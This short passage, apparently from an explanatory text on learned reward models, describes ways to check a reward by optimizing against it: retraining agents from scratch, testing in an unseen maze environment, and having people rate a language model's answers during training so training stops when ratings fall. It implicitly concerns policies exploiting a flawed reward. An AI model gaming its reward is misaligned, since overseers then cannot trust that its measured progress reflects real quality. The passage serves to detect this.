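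For that, she has to optimize against the reward and examine the result. McKinney and colleagues recommend routinely training new agents from scratch as a check, and Fu and colleagues' maze experiment is an example of doing so in an environment not used in training. With a language model, she can ask people to rate new answers at intervals during training and stop when the ratings fall.
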